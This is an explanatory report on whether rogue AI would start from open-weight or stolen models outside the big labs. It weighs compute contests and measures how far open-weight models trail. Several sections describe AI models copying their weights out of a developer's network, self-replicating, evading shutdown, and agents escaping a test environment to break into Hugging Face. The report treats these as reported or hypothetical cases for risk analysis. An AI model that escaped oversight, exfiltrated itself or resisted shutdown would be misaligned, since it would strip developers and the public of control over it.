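# Open-weight and stolen models as origins of rogue AI outside the largest compute holders

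## What it means for a rogue AI to start outside the large compute holders

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues ends its developer and operator did not authorise and that nobody effectively controls. People who worry about such systems disagree about where a serious one would come from. It might start on a few rented or hijacked machines, running a model that somebody downloaded from the internet and altered, in which case it would face companies and states with vastly more computing power. It might instead start inside an AI company, on some of the hundreds of thousands of chips the company uses to train and run its models. It would then already be on its opponents' hardware, and quite possibly be a copy of their best model.

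"Large compute holders" are the few cloud companies, AI laboratories and states that own or rent most of the world's AI chips. A rogue AI has an outside origin if it starts on hardware that none of them is using for its own AI work. This includes hardware rented from a large holder, so a person who rents eight chips by the hour from a cloud company is an outsider, even though the company owns the chips and can switch them off. A state that runs a model in its own large data centres is not an outsider, even if the model is stolen.

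### Weights, and who can run them

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, states that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

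Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion of them, so at one byte per weight the file would take up about 120 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating any of the training. This is why RAND, an American research institute, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A thief who copies them gets the benefit of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power.

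Running a trained model is called inference, and a single copy needs only a tiny part of the hardware that training took. But hardware still limits what someone with a model's weights can do with them. If one copy needs eight chips (an invented figure for illustration), someone with 80 chips can run ten copies, while a company with 200,000 chips can run 25,000. The computing power available during inference also increasingly affects the quality of the answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers have made large gains on hard problems by letting them work for longer. So an outsider could have the same weights as a large laboratory and still get much less out of them.

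An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. Many people call these models "open source", but most of their developers keep back the training code and data. A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer, so others can use it only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Bengio and colleagues set out a finer scale, from models that no user can reach to releases that include the weights, training data and code. For rogue AI, the important step on that scale is the one at which others can download the weights. The provider of a closed model can monitor requests, shut an account or change the model for every user at once, but a developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded.

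Nobody can recall a published file, either. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier for casual malicious users. But a takedown doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

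People who have the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, usually to improve it at a particular job, and takes far less data and computing power than the original training. In one line of work that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it lets some of a closed model's abilities spread without anybody copying its weights. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same methods to remove a model's refusals or increase its ability to do harm. Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning, but they run it on a service they control and can refuse a job.

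### Four routes to outside hardware

The simplest way for a dangerous system to end up on outside hardware is for a person to fine-tune an open-weight model and direct it. A fraud gang might train away the model's refusals and have it write to victims or break into company networks. Breaking into networks requires an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it take actions as well as produce text. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in a 2026 Fortune commentary that an agent could do anything on a computer that a person could do.

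A person may also lose control of such a model through carelessness, for example by giving an agent money, wide permissions and no working off switch, or may give up control on purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention malice and the belief that humans should have less control over AI systems as motives, and add that people who become emotionally attached to an AI system may want to free it from restrictions on ethical grounds. They consider it very uncertain how common such motives are and whether the people who have them could get a future system to undermine human control.

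A rogue AI could also start when a thief runs a stolen closed model. The thief might be an intruder or an employee, and Bengio and colleagues say interested parties range from amateur hackers to nation-states. Closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, so the thief would probably have a stronger model than any available to download for free. The thief would have none of a company's reputational, legal or commercial reasons to run it carefully, but would still need to find chips to run it on.

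Finally, a model may copy its own weights out of the developer's network. Platformer, a technology newsletter, writes that a model that can escape its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which a developer tests it, could eventually send out its weights and set itself up elsewhere on the internet. To do so, it would have to get a very large file past the company's network controls, obtain suitable machines and start a working copy there. Installing a working copy on another machine is self-replication, whether the copy is of the same model or a different one. An agent that somebody has set loose using an open-weight model could also replicate, and more easily, because it could simply download the weights.

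One kind of system falls between these routes. An agent can keep its instructions and notes on a rented machine while sending every request to a closed model over the internet. It could spread, in a sense, by copying its notes to new machines, but the model's weights would stay on the provider's chips. If the provider noticed, it could stop the agent by closing the accounts. That would no longer work if the agent switched to a downloaded model.

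### Where misuse ends and rogue AI begins

A criminal who uses a fine-tuned model to attack hospital networks is misusing AI. The attack may do enormous harm, but the model is not rogue, because he still controls it. It stops when he tells it to, and the attack ends if the police seize his machines. The same is true of a thief whose stolen model does as he says. The criminal's model becomes rogue if it carries on after he has told it to stop, or if it has installed itself on machines he cannot reach, and this can happen without any change to its weights.

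Deliberate release is hard to classify. Suppose someone instructs an agent to copy itself around the internet and earn money forever, then throws away the passwords. The operator authorised those goals, so on a strict reading the agent is still following instructions. It seems more sensible to call it rogue once the operator can no longer stop or redirect it, because an authorisation gives no control if nobody can withdraw it. This fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which requires only that a system has come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, whatever anyone originally intended.

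An experiment showing that an afternoon of fine-tuning removes a model's refusals is evidence about misuse, but a rogue AI would also have to keep working without its operator, find hardware and survive attempts to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues list three requirements for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it against human control, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Somebody with an open-weight model can supply the propensity through training or instruction, and much of the opportunity by giving the model money and passwords. Capability is harder to supply, because fine-tuning starts from what the downloaded model can already do. This is a large part of why it matters how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

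People also use the word "rogue" more loosely than this. When agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, headlines called them rogue, but the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that they had not really run amok. A critic quoted in a Fortune (2026) article on similar cases said that Anthropic's agents had done exactly what people told them to do. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, emphasises that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions against real systems. Both points can be true, because an agent can pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody approved. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a stricter test from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who says that a true rogue AI has escaped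 its servers and is acting to evade human control, and that anything less is misbehaviour.

Hammond's test helps separate an alarming incident from a lasting loss of control, but it is less useful for asking where rogue AI begins, because it requires the system to have left its servers. A system running unnoticed inside a company's own data centre would not count as rogue, however little control the company had over it. Every rogue AI would therefore be outside more or less by definition.

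### A model that escapes began inside

A model that copies its own weights out of a large compute holder goes rogue inside that holder, even though it ends up on outside hardware and may then look like any other small system on a few rented machines. By the time the first copy left, the model had already acted without authorisation on the holder's chips, and the holder had failed to notice or stop it. Counting this route as an outside start would make the large holders look safer than they are.

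The escaped model might also be better than anything the public could download, because companies use models internally before they release them. Copies of it might remain inside the company. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, covers the inside case in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

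A model can have a motive even if nobody has given it a harmful instruction, because training can produce unintended goals without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that produced the intended behavior only while the coin stayed put. The researchers could see this error at once, but a company might take much longer to discover one in a model that does its research and writes its code.

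### The optimist's picture in four premises

Some optimists about AI risk expect dangerous AI to start small, with an outsider who alters a downloaded model or steals a better one, and they expect the large holders to contain it. That expectation depends on four premises:

- Outsiders have weaker models than the large compute holders.
- Outsiders have little compute, so they can run few copies of whatever model they have.
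- The large holders' own AI systems stay under control.
- The large holders use their advantage in models and compute for defence.

If the premise about models or the premise about compute fails, the other can partly compensate. If a thief obtained a leading model, a shortage of chips would still limit what he could do with it, at least for a while. An outsider who hijacked a large number of machines might still have only a second-rate model to run on them. No other premise compensates if the holders lose control of their own systems. A rogue AI could then start with the strongest model and a large share of the chips, and the holders would be trying to organise a defence with AI systems they could not trust.

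## The argument that outside threats start small, and the objections to it

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the optimistic case in a January 2024 interview with TIME. Asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI, he answered that "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and compared the good AIs to police and armies. He wanted developers to open the technology up as widely as possible so that progress would be fast and bad actors would always trail behind.

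Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case six months later in a piece that TIME also covered. He expected companies and governments with a lot of compute to use their own AI to police less sophisticated actors who misused open models, as long as everyone had similar generations of models.

LeCun assumes the defenders have better models than the attackers, while Zuckerberg assumes they have similar models but many more chips. Publishing the weights of a leading model weakens LeCun's argument, because it narrows the attackers' disadvantage, but it doesn't affect Zuckerberg's. Both men worked for a company that was giving its models away, so they had a commercial reason to think the danger was small, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

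LeCun also doubted that outsiders could get the hardware. He told Wired in December 2023, Business Insider reported, that criminals and terrorists would need money, talent, and 2,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) in a place where nobody could detect them. That figure makes more sense for training a model than for running one that somebody else has trained.

Neither LeCun nor Zuckerberg has changed his position much since. In his keynote at UN Open Source Week 2026, LeCun called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He also said that current language models are smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics. This offers limited reassurance, because breaking into computers relies heavily on coding. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg again argued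 for broad distribution, on the grounds that concentrated control of superintelligence would be worse for everyone else (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had earlier allowed for exceptions, though, saying on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model (Fortune, 2025).

Yoshua Bengio, first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, takes the opposite view. In a talk titled *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he granted that open-weight models speed up safety research and spread power. But he said that once such models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can prevent bad actors from using them, and that some people might want to see humanity disappear.

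### Why the large holders should meet dangerous abilities first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the most fully developed reason to expect outsiders to trail. In its model, a developer spends an amount of money i on training compute, which buys H(i) computing operations at a rate that depends on hardware prices. Training turns those operations into performance, p = A(H(i)), at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Both H and A improve over time, so the same performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

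As a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But a given budget also buys better performance than before, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the richest developers too. Suppose models gain some dangerous ability once they pass a certain level of performance. A large investor reaches that level first, a mid-sized company later and an individual later still. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor's models are well beyond it.

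This gives the large investor a period in which it alone has the ability. It can then test for the danger, warn governments and build defences, for example by having its model find security holes before weaker models can exploit them. The lead may grow, because the leaders have also been spending more. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and the reported cost of GPT-4 at up to $100 million in 2023.

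This argument has several weaknesses, most of which the paper discusses. The basic model assumes that people can only use AI models they have trained themselves. If a developer publishes its weights or a thief copies them, individuals no longer have to wait for training to become cheap, and the developer loses its lead however much it spent.

Some dangerous abilities may also need little compute. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could be crucial to designing biological weapons. A developer may also fail to notice what its own model can do, and so waste the time it had to prepare. On some tasks, performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. If a harmful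 ability has a similar ceiling, the leaders reach it first and everyone else catches up. The leaders would still have more chips and could run more copies for defence, as in Zuckerberg's version of the argument.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the most general argument for why having more resources should be enough. Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as they have, so humans as a whole should expect to keep 99%.

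The strategy-stealing assumption makes the groups equally effective. It holds that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount. Christiano adds that the influence should be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. So the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't show how the first player should play. Similarly, Christiano argues that the majority has some option at least as good as imitating its rival, without recommending imitation itself,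 and in practice the majority could probably do better, for example by working together to shut the rival down.

Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. The first is that people may be able to build powerful AI but not get it to pursue their goals. A rival whose goals the AI happens to share could then gain influence by building more of it, and nobody else could do the same. The large holders don't really control the 99% if they lose control of their own systems in this way.

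He also points out that humans are fragile. Suppose a rogue AI threatens to destroy most of the world's crops unless people hand over some of their resources. People can't usefully make the same threat in return, since an AI doesn't need food. Even though they hold far more resources, they may concede some because they would lose more in a fight. The symmetry argument works when one side's loss is always the other's gain, but the AI wouldn't gain what people lost if a war ruined their farmland.

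People may also care less than an AI about influence in the distant future. They spend resources on living well now, so an AI that saved everything would gain on them. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI and thinks the basic argument still holds.

The conclusion is also about shares of influence, and it doesn't rule out harm. Humans could keep 99% of their influence over the future and still suffer a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

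### A stolen file without the chips to run it

An outsider who obtains a leading model immediately has a model as good as its developer's. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why this may help less than it seems. He wrote when reports suggested that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 models were doing much better by using more compute on each problem. If progress came mostly from compute used while a model runs, a thief would avoid the relatively low cost of training the model but would still have to pay the higher cost of running it.

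Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to increasing training compute by about 0.7 factors of ten, or about fivefold. A thief with a thousandth of the developer's chips who tried to do as much work as the developer would have a thousandth of the compute for each task, which is three factors of ten less. By Ord's rule, this is equivalent to losing 2.1 factors of ten in training compute, so the model would perform as if its training run had been about 126 times smaller. The thief could avoid this loss by doing a thousandth as many tasks at full quality.

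Heavy inference also cuts the number of copies anyone can run. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies of a new model and the thief has enough for a thousand. If good performance later requires 100 times as much compute per copy, the company can run 10,000 copies and the thief can run ten. The company still has 1,000 times as many copies as the thief, but a thousand copies could do many things that ten couldn't.

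Ord describes two situations in which the protection fails. In the first, the thief has only a few important tasks. Ord estimates that a GPT-4-level model has about 10^12 parameters, was trained on 10^13 tokens and uses 10^3 tokens for an ordinary answer. Ignoring constant factors, as he does, a thief with 0.1% of the training compute could produce about ten million ordinary answers, or 100 answers with 100,000 times the usual compute for each. If the thief needs only one very good plan, or one way into a particular network, 100 attempts may be plenty. Extra compute often stops helping after a point, although Ord noted that the laboratories were quickly raising that limit.

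The second use of inference is in training, where a developer can have a model work on problems for a long time and then distil its answers into a new model. DeepMind did this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program searched through possible moves, learned to predict what the search would find, and then searched again from that better starting point. Even without search, the final version played at about the level of a human professional. If language models improve in this way, the developer runs the long computation once and the weights retain the gains. A thief who copies the weights gets those gains without repeating the computation. Developers use inference in both ways, so stolen weights are worth less, as Ord argues, but nobody knows how much less.

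### A rogue system with a thousandth of the compute

Suppose that the defenders have a million chips, a rogue system has 1,000, or 0.1% as many, and both run the same model. (These figures are invented.) Both are searching for a single unknown security flaw in a widely used program, which the defenders will fix if they find it first. If every chip is equally likely to make the discovery, the rogue system has a 1 in 1,001 chance of finding the flaw first. This is a contest of matched effort, in which both sides do the same kind of work towards the same goal, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute. If the defenders doubled their chips, they would roughly halve the risk.

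Now suppose there are 1,000 such flaws in 1,000 separate programs, and that any one of them is enough for a disaster. The defenders still win about 999 races out of every 1,000, but the chance that the rogue system wins at least one is 1 − (1,000/1,001)^1,000, or about 63%. With 5,000 flaws it is over 99%. The share is the same as before, but it is no longer enough, because the defenders have to win every race.

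Defenders can regain much of the protection by making an attacker succeed more than once to cause a disaster. If each target has two separate flaws and an attacker must find both before the defenders do, the chance of a disaster at any one target falls to about one in a million. Across 1,000 targets, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.1%. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on how many things can go wrong independently and how many of them must go wrong together to cause a disaster.

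Some harms are different because they need a fixed amount of compute and nobody is racing to prevent them. Suppose designing a weapon takes 500 chips for a month. The rogue system has 1,000 chips, so it can do the work. The defenders' chips, however many they have, matter only if they use them to find the system or block a later step. If the work took 20,000 chips for a month, the rogue system could still finish it in 20 months, provided it could spread the work out over time and stay hidden.

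The minimum number of chips a rogue system needs may also fall. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of GPT-4's standard was dropping about fourfold a year. At that rate, a requirement of 20,000 chips would drop below 1,000 in a little over two years, so a rogue system would get closer to meeting it without gaining any hardware. Defenders would have had the same ability for most of that time and so a chance to prepare, though whether preparation helps depends on the kind of harm.

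### When attack costs less than defence

Critics of the optimistic view doubt the example's assumption that a chip does as much for an attacker as for a defender. If it took 1,000 chips to defend against one attacking chip, the rogue system with 1,000 chips would be evenly matched with defenders who had a million.

TIME's interviewer asked LeCun what made him sure that attack wouldn't be stronger than defence. LeCun answered mostly about the AI systems of the time. He cited a RAND study that found they gave no real help to people trying to make biological weapons, but he acknowledged that future systems were "a different story". For those, he relied on defenders staying ahead, which assumes that attack won't be stronger than defence.

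Pilz and colleagues take the problem more seriously. They cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of how the balance between attacker and defender shifts in various kinds of military conflict as both sides invest more. The results varied widely, and some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. In their own example, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. A cure has to work in a human body and then reach the people who need it, and extra chips do little to speed up either step.

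One reply is that defenders don't have to use the same means as the attacker. A person with a design for a pathogen still needs laboratory equipment and DNA, so governments can restrict the equipment and have suppliers screen orders. These controls could work well, but they have little to do with who owns the most chips. A compute advantage helps more in computer security, because a defender with the better model can search its own code for flaws before anyone attacks it. The optimist's case that the side with more compute wins is therefore fairly strong for hacking but weak for biology.

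The rogue system may also move first. If it plans a single surprise attack, the defenders can copy that plan only if they know the system exists, and a thousandfold advantage in chips doesn't help them while they aren't looking for it.

### Defenders have laws to obey and a great deal to protect

A rogue system can put all of its effort into one target, while the defenders have to cover hospitals, banks, power companies and everything else. If they spread a million chips evenly over 10,000 organisations, each gets 100. The rogue system can then use 1,000 chips against any one of them, ten times as many as that organisation has for its defence.

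This overstates the difficulty, since defenders can share their results. A company that finds a flaw in a common program can send the fix to all 10,000 organisations with hardly more effort than sending it to one, so spreading chips evenly among the organisations would be a foolish way to defend them. But sharing works only for software the organisations have in common, and only if they install the fix. A hospital with old machines and no security staff may not install it for months.

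Legal limits are harder to overcome. Pilz and colleagues note that a defensive AI system might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act there without waiting for a human. Protecting people from AI manipulation might require reading their private messages. Owning the chips doesn't entitle a company to do these things, and Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to grant permission, or pay for the work when companies have no incentive to do it. Some participants in online debates about rogue AI go further, suggesting that a full defence might require measures most organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing large numbers of AI agents that themselves break the law to seize resources.

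A rogue system could also increase its share of compute by hacking into other people's machines, whereas defenders buy their chips. In theory, it could gather more compute than a law-abiding company owns. That would take very strong hacking ability, though, and a defender with the same model could use it to secure those machines first.

LeCun's comparison with police and armies has the same problem. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. That is true, but police officers also have the authority to search houses and arrest people, and a company with a large data centre has no comparable authority over other people's computers. Some of the large compute holders may also be dangerous themselves. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry,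 a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use open models to entrench their power.

### Surviving without winning

The arguments so far are about who would win a contest, but a rogue system might not need to win one. People who worry about this point to autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an agent copies itself, finds its own money and computers, and adjusts to changing conditions. The forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* describes open source as a severe threat for this reason. It calls for a nonproliferation treaty before AI systems acquire the ability, arguing that afterwards it would be too late.

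Others defend the concern more modestly, arguing that a rogue AI of about human ability might be difficult to shut down completely even if governments made a concerted effort. It could recruit people to buy chips in shops, set up fake companies and run as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. Guerrilla groups and criminal hacking networks have survived a lot of pressure in much this way.

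But the same people don't claim that rogue agents would get even 5% of the world's AI chips, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. They agree that an agent that merely survived couldn't take over or even do much damage without far greater abilities or resources. Some of them expect the agents' position to get worse over time, as manufacturers and governments handle new chips more carefully.

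Sceptics argue that, to stay relevant, a rogue system would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with a tiny fraction of their compute. If it tried to grow quickly, it would become easier to find, because more copies would mean more payments, more network traffic and more people who might reveal it. Governments could seemingly restrict payments for compute, although the other side replies that nobody is tracking a great many of the chips that already exist.

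The danger from a small start depends heavily on growth. Suppose a rogue system starts with 1,000 chips, a 0.1% share, and doubles them twice a year while the defenders double theirs once a year. It would take about ten years to catch up, which leaves the defenders a lot of time to notice. If it only grows as fast as they do, its share stays at 0.1%, but after five doublings it has 32,000 chips. That makes it no more dangerous in a contest decided by relative compute, but much more dangerous if some harm needs a fixed 20,000 chips.

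A rogue system that merely survives is a serious threat mainly if it becomes more dangerous over time, either because the compute needed for some great harm is falling or because its own compute is growing in absolute terms without anyone noticing. Otherwise, a hidden system with 1,000 chips would be expensive for the police to deal with but not a serious threat.

### If the leaders stop and the outsiders don't

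The defenders stay ahead because they keep developing new abilities. Pilz and colleagues note that their lead could narrow if the leading developers put safety first, and that a collective pause would probably work only while few actors had the dangerous ability. During a long pause, the access effect would continue to let more people build what the leaders had decided not to build. A hypothetical six-month lead would be gone after a six-month pause if outsiders kept improving at their old rate.

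They probably would not keep improving at that rate, because most outsiders don't train leading models and depend on what large developers publish. If the pause covered the companies that release open-weight models, outsiders would have only what they had already downloaded, plus whatever they could add through fine-tuning and better software. The objection would still apply in full if the pause covered only a few cautious companies, because the others would keep publishing.

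A rogue AI that could do research would be a harder case, since it wouldn't depend on anyone's releases. This is one of the main worries for defenders of the replication concern, because a system with few chips might outpace a laboratory that has stopped, though not one working at full speed. Critics answer that a world able to agree on a serious slowdown could also agree to cut rogue agents off from compute. Defenders accept that this would reduce the risk, but they think scattered agents might be considerably harder to track down than companies are to slow down, since companies have employees and known addresses. One defender guessed that having powerful AI systems outside human control would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Judging by that guess, the two sides disagree less than the language of the debate suggests.

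A pause in training wouldn't take away the leaders' chips, either. They could move chips from training to defence and run more copies of their existing models. In the example above, they would still have a million chips to the rogue system's 1,000, and more of the million would be free for defence.

If the largest compute holders held back a new model because it was too dangerous to publish, but it did what they told it to, they could safely use it for defence. If they held it back because they couldn't control it, running a million copies would make matters worse, and they would have to fall back on older, weaker models that they trusted. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that models that are hard to control would be hard to use for defence.

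## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

Most outsiders would have to use a model they can download. Several organisations now compare these open-weight models with closed ones, and they generally find that the best open-weight models trail by about three to ten months. Much of the spread in their estimates comes from differences in what they test and how they calculate the lag.

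### Months behind and points behind

An open-weight model's capability lag is the number of months since the best closed model last scored no higher than that model did. The gap in points is the best closed score minus the best open-weight score on a given date. On a graph of scores against time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight lines, and the gap in points is the vertical distance.

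Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures both the lag in time and the gap in capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months and the average gap at 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points since the start of that year.

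The gap appears to have widened slightly, but the evidence is weak. The precise figure in 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed its method before the second measurement. The gap has also varied a lot. In mid-2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and closed models did not pull ahead again until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

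The two figures from May 2026 seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points should take almost seven months, but Epoch's estimate of the lag is only four months.

Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule about what counts as catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates them many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. An open-weight model can therefore count as matching a closed model that is probably a little better. The gap in points includes no such allowance. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The remaining difference is less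 than a month, well within the uncertainty in the gap (7 to 11 points, or about six to nine months of progress).

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch scores it at 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), which came out in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on 18 November 2025. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of more than eight months. Epoch counts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the open-weight model. On its stricter rule, that would be the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release, which gives a lag of five months. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the time since a closed model reached roughly K2.6's level, and the second measures the time since one clearly passed it.

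These lags all measure how long ago the frontier was at the level open-weight models have now reached. Defenders would rather know how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier, but nobody can measure that until it happens. The two figures can differ a lot if the leaders have just made an unusually large jump or if the pace of progress changes. Before reasoning models arrived, the ECI frontier rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would have represented 16 months of progress.

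Extrapolating the lag has not worked well either. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular combined score, and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take this projection very seriously. The same exercise on 18 separate benchmarks showed that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

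### Tests that developers cannot practise on

The questions in public benchmarks are on the internet, so developers can tune their models to them or accidentally train on the answers. Private benchmarks make this harder. Independent researchers measured, across 17 benchmarks, how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each score threshold. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch also warns that its own figures may understate the gap because of tuning and leaked answers.

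DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On DeepSeek's own figures it was about as capable as US models that were two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) settled on its benchmarks before it saw any results, and included some non-public ones. CAISI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Here are some of its scores, with two closed models for comparison:

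| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics, public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

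The mathematics test can't reveal a gap, because all three models get nearly full marks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the era it was made in, so a single fixed set is a bad way to compare models over several years. Test secrecy doesn't explain every gap, since the hacking challenges are public and the gap on them is still large. DeepSeek hadn't reported results on those challenges and may have put less work into hacking.

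CAISI combines the benchmarks using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model i an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, then fits both to the results. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the scale CAISI reports, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

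Hosting bugs may account for some of the gap on private benchmarks. People who run these benchmarks don't want to send their questions to the developer, so they often test a copy of the model on another company's servers. Bugs that are hard to spot can make the copy slightly worse than the original. This would lower open-weight scores, mostly on private benchmarks, and make the lag look longer than it is.

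It can't be the whole explanation, though. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond to check for errors, and still found a lag of eight months. It did the same with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Reproducing scores on exam questions wouldn't necessarily expose a fault that appears only in long agent runs, so the objection still has some force. Private benchmarks also aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to questions from one of the 17, and the puzzles in another have passed through AI companies' services. If this raised the scores of closed models, it too would exaggerate the gap.

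Other unusual tests also tend to give longer lags. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found in 2025 that no open-weight model had matched OpenAI's o1 models after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning problems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind when Epoch tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture in September 2026. A rogue AI would face situations that no benchmark covers, so six to eight months is probably a better estimate of how far it would generally trail the frontier than three or four.

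### How far behind in hacking

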